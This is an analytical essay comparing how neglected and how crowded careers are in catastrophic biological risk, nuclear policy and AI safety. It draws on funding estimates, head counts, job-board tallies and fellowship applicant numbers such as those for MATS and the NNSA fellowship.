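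The $40 million is probably out of date too. Wiblin describes Snyder-Beattie's job as spending "hundreds of millions of dollars", but does not say over how many years. If he spent $200 million over four years, his programme alone would average $50 million a year, more than the 2024 estimate for the whole category. One of its grantees, ProEquip, is now working towards a stockpile of protective equipment for essential workers in the United States. A stockpile on the scale Snyder-Beattie described would cost $300 million, so a few large orders could multiply the spending without adding many people.

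Governments have also begun to pay for some of the same things. The 2026 US federal budget includes money to develop a "Biothreat Radar" detection system, which 80,000 Hours lists as an opportunity for people who want to detect unknown pathogens. A count of only specialist charities will leave out the people who build this system.

### Nuclear philanthropy and the departure of its largest funder

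Private funding for nuclear risk reduction is of a similar size. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put it at about $47 million a year, using data from a network of peace and security funders. It pays for work such as research, policy analysis and public campaigns, mostly outside government. Toma contrasts this with $63.4 billion a year from the US government, but that money is largely for nuclear weapons capabilities, so the two figures can't be added to estimate total spending on risk reduction.

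About $15 million of the yearly total came from the MacArthur Foundation, a charity that had supported the field for more than 40 years. According to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, its board decided in early 2021 to stop funding the field by the end of 2023. A consultant's review had found that its grants achieved important results but that its main nuclear project was unlikely to succeed in the five years remaining. The foundation had made roughly $100 million in nuclear grants from 2015 to 2020. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* reports that it then gave about $30 million in 52 final grants.

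People in the field disagree about how much of their funding came from MacArthur. Toma's figures imply 32 per cent, and Gross, in *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*, says roughly 30 per cent of a total of $40–50 million. MacArthur itself reportedly estimated about 45 per cent, and the head of a Harvard programme that depended on its grants suggested 40 to 55 per cent.

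Yearly totals can explain most of the difference. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* quotes them from the same funders' database that Toma used. The right-hand column is based on MacArthur giving its average of $15 million every year, which is only approximately true.

| Year | Total nuclear philanthropy | $15 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
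| 2016 | $45.9 million | 33% |
| 2017 | $72.9 million | 21% |
| 2018 | $83.7 million | 18% |
| 2019 | $49.8 million | 30% |
| 2020 | $33.5 million | 45% |
| 2021 | $27.2 million | 55% |

An average over several years gives about 30 per cent, while 2020 alone gives 45. The estimates may also cover different groups, since the 45 per cent refers mainly to American civil society organisations. The 2021 total could be too low if some grants had not yet reached the database. But if the fall after 2018 was real, the $40–50 million that Gross gives as the current total may be too high for 2026, because it is very close to Toma's average for earlier years.

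New money replaced part of the loss. Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker that advises large donors, expected to give about $10 million a year, so Toma forecast a gap of around $5 million a year after 2023. She still predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". However, an evaluation published by the MacArthur Foundation found that many of the field's core organisations had made progress on their financial problems. The foundation was closing several other large programmes at around the same time, and grantees said in Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding* that the nuclear field faced the most acute difficulties.

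Neither Toma nor Gross gives a head count, but dividing the money by the cost of an employee gives a very rough estimate. If one full-time employee costs $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including rent and travel, $47 million would pay for about 190 to 310 people. If the total has fallen to $27 million, it would pay for about 110 to 180. These numbers leave out diplomats, safeguards inspectors, and academics whose universities pay them. The part of the field that philanthropy supports therefore seems about as small as Bakerlee's 160.

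### People working on AI safety

Bakerlee compares his figure of 160 people in biology with AI safety, where he says more than 200 organisations are working. He got the figure of 200 by asking an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, and checking the answer with a colleague. The comparison makes biology look neglected, although one figure is a count of people and the other a count of organisations, which can have one employee or a hundred.

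A count from September 2025, which allows a better comparison, found about 1,100 full-time equivalents in AI safety, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same person had counted about 400 in 2022. For the new count, they used an AI research tool to help find AI safety organisations, then visited each one's website and estimated its staff.

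This method can undercount or overcount. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that it had 18 technical staff where the list had 10, and added that several Chinese groups were missing. University researchers who work on safety without using that label are also missing. But someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought that perhaps only a quarter of its work was relevant. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

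80,000 Hours' February 2026 article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives the newest and a higher estimate, with "only a few thousand" people focused on the most important challenges from AI. These include the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power, which some counts of AI safety might leave out. Bakerlee's 200 organisations would employ about 2,000 people, a number in between, if they matched the average of about ten people per organisation in the 2025 lists.

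AI safety therefore has about seven times as many people as Bakerlee's biology count if the total is 1,100, and nearly twenty times as many if it is 3,000. Part of the difference arises because the counts use different rules. The 2025 lists include 135 people at government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States, and some of them may not meet Bakerlee's test that the work be aimed directly at an existential risk. Without those 135 people, the ratio would still be about six to one.

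A ratio of people says little without the size of each risk. Suppose that each doubling of a field removes the same fraction of its risk. One more person's contribution is then proportional to

size of the risk ÷ number of people already working on it

With a risk of 2 per cent for biology, the middle of Snyder-Beattie's range, the formula gives 2 ÷ 160, or 0.0125. For AI, the 30 per cent that he discussed as a possibility gives 30 ÷ 1,100, or 0.027, about twice as high. With 3,000 people in AI safety, the AI figure falls to 0.010, slightly below the figure for biology. It is also lower than biology's if AI safety has 1,100 people but the risk from AI is 10 per cent. The head counts are too uncertain to settle the comparison, even for someone who is sure about the risks.

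The assumption about doubling is also open to challenge. Snyder-Beattie thinks biological risk is very tractable, so a given amount of work would remove a larger fraction of it. 80,000 Hours agrees that it seems relatively tractable, because researchers know of several concrete measures that would very probably help. However, 80,000 Hours considers AI safety more neglected, because it compares AI safety with the whole of biosecurity and public health. Bakerlee compares AI safety with 160 specialists and concludes that biological risk is more neglected.

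### How the totals change with the definition

Neither comparison is simply wrong. This table starts with the narrowest group in biology and adds others. The last two rows rest on two invented assumptions. The first is that the US biodefence budget of $27 billion supports one worker for every $500,000, or 54,000 workers in all. The second is that 1 or 10 per cent of their work concerns the worst case.

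| Who counts | People |
|---|---|
| Defence-in-depth only | Under 30 |
| Everyone with a full-time job aimed at existential biological risk | 160 |
| The 160, plus state epidemiologists in preparedness and outbreak forecasting | About 330 |
| The 160, plus 1% of US biodefence work | 700 |
| The 160, plus 10% of US biodefence work | About 5,600 |

In the third row, counting the 145 preparedness epidemiologists and 29 forecasters from CSTE's survey in full doubles the total, although they probably spend most of their working time on hurricanes, seasonal flu and other ordinary emergencies.

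If 1 per cent of biodefence work is counted, AI safety's 1,100 people are only about one and a half times as many as those working on catastrophic risk in biology. If 10 per cent is counted, the biology group is five times as large as the AI safety group. A fair comparison would also have to count more people on the AI side. Many engineers at AI companies make models harder to misuse or protect them from theft without calling themselves safety researchers, and a small fraction of their time could add up to hundreds of people. Counting a share of biodefence but only self-described AI safety staff almost automatically makes AI look more neglected.

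In nuclear risk the problem is worse, because people disagree about which jobs reduce the risk. Counting a tenth of the work of the roughly 7,000 Air Force and Navy guards as preventing the theft or misuse of a warhead would add the equivalent of 700 people, more than twice the highest estimate of philanthropically funded staff. Counting one per cent of the 62,000 people in the US nuclear security enterprise would add 620. A supporter of deterrence might count many more of them, and an arms control advocate might think that some of them increase the risk.

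The right definition depends on what the newcomer would do. If they want to develop vaccines, the thousands of people already doing similar work reduce the value of one more, whatever those people's motives. But very few people are testing whether a household can turn a bedroom into a clean room with tape and fans. For a newcomer who wants to do that, the biodefence budget hardly matters, and 30 or 160 is much closer to the relevant number than 5,600.

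### Why a tiny field may have no job to offer

Economists and grantmakers call a problem neglected when little effort goes into it compared with its importance. The easiest and most useful tasks are then more likely to remain undone, so an extra person should achieve more. Neglect therefore raises the value of the work someone does once hired, but doesn't improve their chance of being hired.

Small fields usually have few openings because they are small. If biology's 160 jobs grow by 25 per cent in a year and 10 per cent of existing staff leave, employers have 56 posts to fill. If AI safety's 1,100 jobs grow by 21 per cent, the trend for technical staff in the 2025 count, and 10 per cent of existing staff leave, employers have about 340 posts to fill. Biology grows faster in this example but still has only a sixth as many openings. Whether those openings are easier to get depends on how many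 people apply.

A field can become more neglected as hiring falls, as the nuclear field did when MacArthur stopped funding it. Fewer people could earn a living trying to prevent nuclear war, which had not become less likely. People in the field expected staff cuts and some closures, and Gross writes that careers specific to nuclear policy have narrowed. A newcomer who took the shrinking budget as a sign that the field needed recruits could end up competing with experienced analysts who had just lost their jobs.

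GCBR work depends on one funder even more heavily than nuclear work does. Open Philanthropy provided about 70 per cent of the money in the 2024 estimate for GCBR priorities, roughly twice MacArthur's average share of nuclear philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy changed its priorities, many of the 160 jobs could disappear within a few years.

For now money is available, and Bakerlee says his team is eager to support promising people with grants, advice and introductions. But many of the projects he lists have nobody in charge yet, so they have no staff budget and no vacancies to advertise. Someone able to start and run one of these projects could create their own job, while a graduate who needs an employer, a salary and a supervisor may have to wait for someone else to start one.

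## Job adverts and applicant numbers in biosecurity, nuclear policy and AI safety

A field with few jobs could still be short of newcomers if even fewer people wanted those jobs. Adverts show how many posts employers are trying to fill and how much experience they ask for, while applicant numbers indicate how many people want the posts. Nobody seems to collect either systematically for work on catastrophic risk, so the evidence comes from one careers organisation's job board, a handful of fellowships, and the accounts of applicants and employers.

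### Biosecurity jobs by experience level

80,000 Hours runs a job board, and an employee who works on it counted the 287 biosecurity roles it had posted in 2025:

| Experience level | Roles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level | 32 | 11% |
| Entry-level or junior | 12 | 4% |
| Junior (1–4 years) | 69 | 24% |
| Junior or mid-level | 31 | 11% |
| Mid-level (5–9 years) | 73 | 25% |
| Mid-level or senior | 20 | 7% |
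| Senior (10 years or more) | 40 | 14% |
| Several levels | 10 | 3% |

Someone with no experience could apply for the 44 roles in the first two rows (15 per cent of the total) and perhaps for a few in the last row. Half of the roles, 144, were open to people with less than five years' experience, and 133 asked for at least five.

These figures measure demand, but whether beginners are scarce also depends on how many apply, and the board does not publish applicant numbers. If 440 beginners applied for the 44 entry-level roles and 266 experienced people applied for the 133 others, there would be ten applicants for each entry-level role and two for each of the others. With 88 beginners and 1,330 experienced applicants, those ratios would be reversed.

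The board's definition of biosecurity is also broad. It posted more biosecurity roles in a year than the number of people Bakerlee counted in the whole field of existential biological risk, so most of the 287 roles were probably outside that field. The employee who counted the roles warned that the board misses some openings and that 80,000 Hours' own values influence which ones it posts. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that the board lists some roles mainly because they build useful skills, and that every role must meet a minimum standard for expected impact.

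In July 2026 the board stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because its manager expected AI to transform the world soon and thought experienced people should work on that. It did not change its policy on biosecurity and nuclear security jobs. Senior jobs in outbreak control might now be missing if the board classes them as global health, so a 2026 count would not be fully comparable with the 2025 one.

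### A dispute about entry-level biosecurity jobs

The employee's count was a reply to an online essay by a young writer who had become interested in biosecurity in 2023. The writer complained that the field offers beginners plenty of introductory courses and short research projects but few full-time jobs. According to the essay, advisers told young people not to waste time on another degree, yet people in the field were excited about former congressional staff, recent PhDs in microbiology and former Google engineers.

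Much of the writer's evidence came from eligibility rules. Applicants to the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative (ELBI), a fellowship, needed a graduate degree, a place on a doctoral programme or three years' professional experience. The current rules, in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Apply to the ELBI Fellowship*, still list graduate study first. The Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons required a graduate degree or doctoral enrolment. The Horizon Fellowship, which places people in US government offices and think tanks, had a junior track for think tanks, but its government tracks strongly preferred applicants with a graduate degree or several years' experience.

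The Brown University Pandemic Center's *Fellowship Announcement* set even stricter requirements, asking for graduate study followed by at least five years of training or experience. It offered at least five places in 2026 to work on policies against biological threats in Africa.

All this shows that prominent fellowships favour people with credentials, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because several of these programmes exist to help people who already have a career. The job-board employee agreed that there were few openings for junior people, but thought the count showed that a preference for experience did not explain this. On this view, beginners find few jobs because the field has few jobs at any level.

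Another reader pointed out that adverts give only the minimum experience required, so a person with eight years' experience may win a job that requires two if competition is strong enough. The writer had also found that many "entry-level" listings were part-time projects or forms for registering interest, and that many "junior" jobs were also open to senior candidates or required a master's degree or doctorate. The writer thought it would be hard to find more than five to ten current positions that a young person without a doctorate could compete for.

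That estimate came from one person's search, mostly in the United States, and nobody in the discussion had data on who got the jobs. Someone could settle much of the dispute by looking up the experience of the people hired for the 113 roles in the first three rows of the table.

A staff member at SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Nucleic Acid Observatory's sewage sequencing, agreed in the discussion that it had hired mostly senior people. But they said it had a fairly junior post open for a bioinformatics engineer, who would write software to analyse genetic data. The post required at least two years' professional experience but no further degree. SecureBio wanted more applicants and was offering a bonus to anyone who referred a good one.

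This is the best sign of scarcity in the exchange, because the post was funded and the employer was willing to pay to find candidates. But it was a single post, and new graduates could not get it. SecureBio had also previously had interested candidates but no funded vacancy for them. The leader of the sequencing project described many earlier conversations with promising software engineers who wanted to work there but had to be told that hiring depended on funding and strategy.

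In 2026 an engineering undergraduate who hoped to work on disease sensors was gloomier, reporting that every biosecurity listing they had seen on LinkedIn had at least 300 applicants per position. The student guessed that there were 50 or more qualified people for each role. *Is biosecurity oversaturated?*, a version of the question about laboratory and computational work, gives the same 50-to-1 ratio as something the writer had heard from others. The ratio is best treated as one person's impression, because applicants can see how many people have applied on LinkedIn, but only the employer can see how many of them could do the job.

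### Applicants for biosecurity and nuclear fellowships

Fellowships publish better applicant numbers than employers do. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that more than 270 people applied for the 25 places in ELBI's 2026 class. ELBI is a part-time programme of three workshops and other events over a year, and its new fellows include staff of the World Health Organization, the European Commission and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The applicants, about 11 per place, were therefore mostly competing for contacts and training to use in careers they had already begun.

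The United Nations' Youth for Biosecurity fellowship received more than 800 applications for 20 places in 2023 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Meet the Youth for Biosecurity Fellows 2023*). By 2025 there were over 2,400 for the same number of places (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Youth for Biosecurity Fellows explore topics related to the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2025). Fellows attended five webinars and spent a week in Geneva, where they watched diplomats discuss how to strengthen the treaty that bans biological weapons.

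The number of applicants then fell to just over 900 in 2026, according to Nakamitsu (2026) in *Remarks to Open the Youth for Biosecurity Fellowship 2026*. Interest in biosecurity is unlikely to have tripled in two years and then fallen by more than 60 per cent in one, so publicity or the application rules may have changed. A single year's figure for a programme like this is weak evidence of how crowded the field is.

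The same UN office runs an even more popular programme on nuclear disarmament, with money from the Japanese government. UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Youth Leader Fund for World without Nuclear Weapons Announces New Group* (2025) reports that the programme had more than 8,400 applications for 100 places. Participants, aged 18 to 29, take online courses, and half go on a study tour to Japan.

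NNSA's one-year graduate fellowship is the closest thing to a job with published applicant numbers. According to NNSA's *Graduate Fellowship Program Class of 2024–2025 Annual Report*, it took 65 of 333 applicants in 2024–2025 and 72 of more than 650 in 2025–2026. The 2025–2026 class was the first to include people with only a bachelor's degree, which probably explains part of the rise in applicants.

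| Programme | Places | Applicants | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBI, 2026 | 25 | 270+ | 11 |
| Youth for Biosecurity, 2023 | 20 | 800+ | 40 |
| Youth for Biosecurity, 2025 | 20 | 2,400+ | 120 |
| UN nuclear disarmament programme, 2025 | 100 | 8,400+ | 84 |
| NNSA graduate fellowship, 2019–2020 | 47 | 238 | 5 |
| NNSA graduate fellowship, 2024–2025 | 65 | 333 | 5 |
| NNSA graduate fellowship, 2025–2026 | 72 | 650+ | 9 |

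The NNSA fellowship leads to further work more clearly than the UN programmes do. About 70 per cent of the 2024–2025 class went on to jobs connected with national security. However, only some of the fellowship concerns nuclear risk reduction as arms controllers would understand it. One fellow reviewed export licences for technology that could help a country build a bomb. Another prepared briefings on producing new plutonium cores for warheads. Whether producing them reduces the risk of nuclear war depends on disputed claims about deterrence.

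The Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship is the most relevant programme for non-governmental nuclear policy. The Scoville Fellowship's *Application Information* describes six to nine months of full-time work for recent graduates at one of 25 peace and security organisations in Washington. The fellowship's applicant numbers would be very useful because it offers beginners real work in the field, but they do not seem to be public, and neither do those for ordinary jobs at nuclear policy organisations.

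### Selection for MATS and for AI safety jobs

AI safety has much better data, mainly because of MATS, a research fellowship that pairs people who want to enter the field with established researchers. In summer 2022, when it first held open applications, MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3 per cent, or about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage of the application.

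For summer 2026 it had about 120 places and about 2,200 applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* breaks the numbers down:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 36% |
| Invited to a test or interview | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one research group | 189 | 9% |
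| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

MATS changed its selection process that summer, so the rise from 4.3 to 5.7 per cent does not show that getting in has become easier.

Language models did much of the early selection. They screened out people who were clearly below a minimum standard and then graded everyone else. For the track on experimental research, which attracted the most applicants, the grades fed into this formula:

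score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical grade was for machine-learning engineering, and the rest was for software engineering and mathematics. MATS left the research grade unchanged if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, multiplied it by 0.85 if the experience came from a neighbouring area, and multiplied it by 0.60 if the experience was distant.

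A scientist whose skills are scarce in biology or nuclear science can be an unremarkable applicant in AI safety, because MATS gives less credit for research it considers less relevant. A hypothetical experienced biologist might be graded 90 out of 100 for research, 50 for technical execution and 80 for soft skills. The biologist's overall score would be 74.5 if MATS considered the research directly relevant, but 56.5 if it considered the research distant.

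For a prospective fellow, the most informative number may be the 63 people on the waiting list. At least one research group had ranked each of them, but MATS had not offered them a place. If one of the 126 had turned down a place, there would usually have been someone else a mentor was willing to take, though it is not known how much worse that person would have been.

A shortage of willing supervisors does not seem to have limited numbers either. MATS accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022, but only 27 per cent for winter 2026. SPAR, a remote programme that people can combine with other commitments, accepted about 300 people in one round, nearly three times as many as MATS, but it does not pay a stipend.

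Employers in AI safety also report large numbers of applicants. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post running special projects. A hiring manager at another said that at least 20 candidates in each round looked qualified enough to go straight to the next stage. These figures come from interviews with a few organisations, and recruiters are most likely to mention posts that attract unusually large numbers of people. Still, the figures suggest that AI safety does not lack people willing to apply.

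For autumn 2026, MATS added a biosecurity track on preventing catastrophic biological risk from AI, and encouraged applications from people with backgrounds in biosecurity or nuclear policy. Applicant numbers for each track would make it possible to compare biosecurity and AI safety under one selection process, which isn't possible with the existing figures.

### What applicant ratios hide

An advert with 300 applicants does not mean that there are 300 people for every job, because most people apply for several. The average number of applications per job is

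people looking × applications each ÷ number of jobs

If 500 people each apply for 30 of the same 50 jobs, each job attracts 300 applicants on average, although there are only ten people per job. If the applicants were equally good, each would have a 10 per cent chance of getting one of the jobs, thirty times the chance suggested by a single advert. The LinkedIn figures could easily exaggerate competition in this way. MATS removed duplicate applications from its data, so its 2,203 applicants are different people, though some will also have applied elsewhere.

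Applicants also vary greatly in quality. Recruiters in AI safety complained of applications written by AI and of CVs that matched the advert too closely to be genuine. One recruiter found that candidates could not discuss the experience on their CVs. Another organisation gave work trials to people with impressive backgrounds and was disappointed by several, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. A count of people who look qualified on paper, such as the student's guess of 50, can therefore be too high or too low.

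People disagree about what a falling acceptance rate shows. One critic of MATS argued that the typical fellow had become less useful as the programme grew, and that many fellows now knew little about why AI might be dangerous. A representative of MATS disagreed, citing the lower acceptance rate, better mentor ratings and better scores on a coding test. The critic replied that more applicants also mean more people trying to look good to the selectors. They were partly talking about different skills. The critic cared about strategic judgement, while most mentors wanted people who could run experiments, and a field can have more than enough people with one skill and too few with the other.

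The number of applicants matters to a newcomer mainly because it affects how good the runner-up is likely to be. If ability were spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the best of ten applicants would on average produce about 10 per cent more value in the job than the second best, and the best of 300 only about 0.3 per cent more.

But most people may be near the bottom, with a few far above everyone else. Under the exponential distribution, a common model of this pattern, the expected gap between the best two candidates stays the same however many people apply. It shrinks only as a share of the best candidate's achievement, from about 34 per cent with ten applicants to 16 per cent with 300. An exceptional person could therefore be much more valuable than the next candidate even in a very crowded field. This assumes that the employer can recognise the best person, which the work trials suggest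 is difficult. Most newcomers are not exceptional, so someone who expects to be about as good as the other applicants has little reason to be encouraged by this calculation.

Posts can also stay open despite hundreds of applications. Some AI safety organisations said they would rather leave a job unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person. One experienced candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Organisations that hire this way could complain of a shortage when their main problem is slow or cautious hiring, but they could also be right to wait if a bad hire would do serious damage. The ratio of applicants to posts can't be used to tell these cases apart.

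Finally, a fellowship may not lead to a job. If a field doubled its fellowships without creating permanent posts, the extra graduates would compete for the same number of openings. MATS does well by this standard. It says that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and that over 80 per cent of fellows receive an extension of six to twelve months. The UN programmes offer training and contacts, and many of their thousands of applicants may never have meant to work in the field.

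### Junior entrants in each field

In biosecurity, the adverts show demand for people with a few years' experience and a particular skill, such as the engineer SecureBio advertised for, and much less demand for people straight from a first degree. The applicant numbers don't suggest a shortage of experienced, skilled people, but the numbers for actual jobs are so poor that a shortage in some technical specialty could go unnoticed.

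There is the least evidence on nuclear policy. A public board for jobs, courses and other opportunities listed 163 opportunities in AI safety, 50 in biosecurity and 21 in nuclear security in one snapshot, and 179, 38 and 14 in another. A beginner who wants to work on arms control outside government may find only a few openings at a time. Inside government, applications to NNSA's fellowship have grown much faster than its places, so a lack of interested graduates is unlikely to explain any difficulty the agency has in recruiting.

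Newcomers to AI safety face plenty of competition, but there are also more places. Clicks on the 80,000 Hours job board are weak evidence that biosecurity is less crowded. About 88 per cent of the board's users since 2025 had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world dramatically, but 80,000 Hours treats biosecurity as related to that transformation, so some of those clicks may have been on biosecurity jobs.

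The fairest available comparison is between MATS and the NNSA fellowship, since both pay people who are mostly near the start of their careers. MATS had about 17 applicants for each offer in summer 2026, and the NNSA fellowship had about nine for each place in its 2025–2026 class. On those figures, the NNSA fellowship was easier to enter. But some of its 72 places are for work on building warheads, so fewer are open to someone who would accept only safeguards or export control posts.

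## What people in the fields say is missing

Applicant numbers show how many people want to enter a field, but not whether they are the kind of people it lacks. People who already work in the field can judge that better. However, many of them also raise or distribute funding, or recruit, and recruiters tend to notice a shortage of recruits.

### Nuclear policy organisations

In December 2021 the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that pays for work against nuclear weapons, surveyed the nuclear policy community and received 158 replies. Its report, *Evolving the Field* (2022), says that two-thirds of respondents named shrinking funding as the most critical challenge. Between 35 and 40 per cent named each of three other problems: organisations that compete and work in isolation, the lack of a mass movement for arms control, and a field stuck in old ideas. A lack of staff or applicants was not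 among the main challenges.

The respondents were not a representative sample. Nearly half were executives or senior leaders, who usually have to raise their organisation's money and so think about funding often. The MacArthur Foundation had also decided earlier that year to leave the field. American respondents were the most worried, with 71 per cent naming funding, but 57 per cent of those in Europe and Asia also named it, though that group had only about 22 people.

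People in the nuclear field had concerns about careers before MacArthur's decision. N Square, which tries to bring new people and methods into the field, based *Greater Than* on interviews with 72 nuclear professionals in Washington in 2019. According to its later summary, *The Greater Than Report*, interviewees almost universally said that the field had no clear routes to promotion and that people moved haphazardly between organisations. Early- and mid-career interviewees wanted better pay, and benefits such as parental leave and health cover that would let them imagine staying. Many described a "toxic" culture that drove good people out.

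N Square reports that its interviewees were particularly vocal about unpaid internships. Employers can rarely fill unpaid positions when beginners are scarce, so these internships suggest that beginners are not in short supply. N Square does not sell staffing estimates, but it runs training for the field, and it chose these themes itself from 270 pages of interview material.

The evaluation of MacArthur's final grants is more recent and looked directly at newcomers. Between December 2022 and July 2024, evaluators spoke to 68 people, about half from organisations that MacArthur funded and the rest mainly outside experts and other funders. MacArthur had spent $5.5 million on programmes to bring new people and organisations into the field, and some participants found jobs there. But the evaluators concluded that the same people had led the field for decades and that newcomers struggled to establish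 themselves. A few grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

Grantees had an obvious reason to stress the harm of losing a funder, but less reason to volunteer that people were leaving because of working conditions, since that reflects badly on the field's employers.

Recruiting more people is an expensive way to enlarge a field if they soon leave. If nuclear policy organisations hired 20 beginners a year and each stayed for three years, the field would have about 60 of these recruits at any time. If they stayed for six years because pay and management improved, it would have about 120 without any extra hiring.

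### Grants and expertise since MacArthur left

A group of foundations called the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers has replaced some of MacArthur's money. The Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025) reports that the group planned to give about $10.2 million in additional grants over two years. That is roughly a third of what MacArthur used to give each year. The association welcomed the news and disclosed that one consortium member, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, also funds the association.

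The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first open call and funded 12, for a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). If every applicant had asked for the average award of about $450,000, the total would have been around $225 million, almost five times Toma's estimate of the field's yearly philanthropic income.

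With about 40 proposals for every grant, nuclear policy seems to have a much greater shortage of money than of people who want to do the work. But many of the proposals may have been poor, and the number of projects doesn't show how many people were involved. All 12 grants went to established organisations, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Atlantic Council, so a newcomer would benefit mainly if one of them advertised a job.

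The consortium's second call, in April 2026, listed "expert talent" as one of its focus areas. But Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) says general capacity-building is "unlikely to be competitive" unless applicants can explain how it would reduce nuclear risk. Funders who thought the main shortage was of recruits would probably be more willing to pay for general training. The call does encourage early-career applicants, particularly for small grants of $50,000 to $200,000.

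The strongest case for a shortage of people comes from universities. *The Future of Security Studies* (Peach and Poulin, 2026) describes a meeting of scholars and practitioners at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in December 2025. Participants worried about a "pipeline" problem. Many scholars understood nuclear strategy during the Cold War, but attention moved to terrorism in the early 2000s and the number of nuclear experts fell. Nuclear weapons are now central to international politics again, and fewer scholars can analyse what is happening.

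The first cause participants gave was a lack of money. Foundations had left the field and the government had cancelled research grants (it later restored some), which made it harder to take on students and fund postdocs. These scholars compete for such money themselves, but their account fits the other evidence.

Nuclear policy could easily lack both experts and jobs at the same time. If a specialist needs ten years to become an expert, a lack of experts today may result from a lack of junior posts ten years ago, and hiring few juniors now would cause another shortage in the 2030s. Gross, a young professional in the field, similarly argues that checking whether countries obeyed arms-control treaties trained generations of inspectors, analysts and diplomats. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and Gross expects that rebuilding these skills would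 take years once the people who have them retire.

### Cuts to government arms-control posts

In July 2025 the US State Department laid off roughly 1,350 employees and merged its two bureaus for arms control and nonproliferation. The Arms Control Association's *Trump, Laureates Agree* (2025) reports that the cuts eliminated the entire Multilateral Nuclear Affairs team.

The Foreign Service Journal (2025) published an anonymous account by an official who had retired that March after 30 years in nonproliferation. The official wrote that layoffs in July "wiped out" offices handling disarmament diplomacy and nuclear challenges from Iran and North Korea. At a retirement ceremony, the official had told younger colleagues that they would work out what to do next, but wrote after the layoffs that "that next generation is in tatters".

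The cuts also affected work on biological weapons. In a later issue of The Foreign Service Journal, a laid-off adviser on chemical and biological weapons described an office that survived because a law had created it, but lost virtually all its working-level federal posts. The adviser had a doctorate in physical science, more than eight years' experience at the department and responsibility for projects worth over $50 million. Graduates applying for policy jobs in 2026 may be competing with people who have similar experience.

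Both accounts come from people who were angry about what had happened to them or their colleagues. The under secretary in charge of arms control gave a Senate committee a very different account, calling the department "leaner and more efficient" (*Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno, 2026). He said the two old bureaus had often been at odds, and that since the merger the new bureau had brought one agreement on civil nuclear cooperation into force and finished negotiating five more.

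Some critics of the layoffs supported the merger. A month before the layoffs, Schwartz and Wier, two former State Department officials, argued in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans* (2025) that money and support for staff would matter much more than the number of bureaus. They thought the real barrier to arms control was that Russia and China had little interest in negotiating. If they are right, more American negotiators could achieve little for now, although the United States would need them if talks resumed.

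DiNanno and the department's critics disagree about whether the cuts were wise, but neither side says the jobs are hard to fill. Employers elsewhere in the nuclear sector do say this. The Stimson Center describes weapons sites and power plants that are losing many specialists to retirement and struggling to recruit and keep others. So a guard force can be short of recruits while experienced arms-control officials are looking for work.

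### Project leaders in biosecurity

People who fund and promote biosecurity say almost the opposite, that money is available but leaders are scarce. Bakerlee, who made the head count of 160, wrote in 2026 that the field is especially short of people who can "truly own crucial projects". Owning a project here means checking that it is worth doing, finding the money and technical help, and taking responsibility for finishing it.

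Bakerlee lists ten projects, each with a target. The target for one is that, by the end of 2027, at least three countries with a combined population of 500 million or more have enough respirators to protect all their critical workers for six months. Another project is a permanent team to check whether an attacker could get dangerous material from DNA suppliers or dangerous information from AI companies. The tenth is to find leaders for the other nine by the end of 2026.

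He thinks that these leaders rarely need a biology degree, and that commitment, judgement and the ability to get things done are much scarcer than technical knowledge. Some projects on his list are exceptions. For example, he wants the team that shows politicians how AI could help someone design a pathogen to have credible expertise in biology.

A reader of the list objected that it favours cheap projects over expensive ones that may matter more, such as building the industrial capacity to develop and make vaccines quickly. Bakerlee considers vaccines and drugs a lower priority because they take a long time to produce and drug companies already spend a lot on research. If the reader is right, the field may need pharmaceutical engineers and large public budgets more than entrepreneurs.

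Another writer, who had talked to people at the forefront of biosecurity, also reported that the field had a clear plan and money for it, but said it lacked entrepreneurial people who could run a large project on their own. The plan, by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, is to delay extreme pandemics by controlling access to dangerous materials, to detect pandemics early, and to defend people with measures such as protective equipment. The writer thought that delay had largely failed and that most of the remaining work was in defense, where the difficulties include manufacturing and supply chains.

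This writer guessed that the next three to five such people who were undecided between biology and AI should choose biology. In AI, other skills, such as machine learning and diplomacy, were scarcer. The advice may no longer be right once fifty people have followed it.

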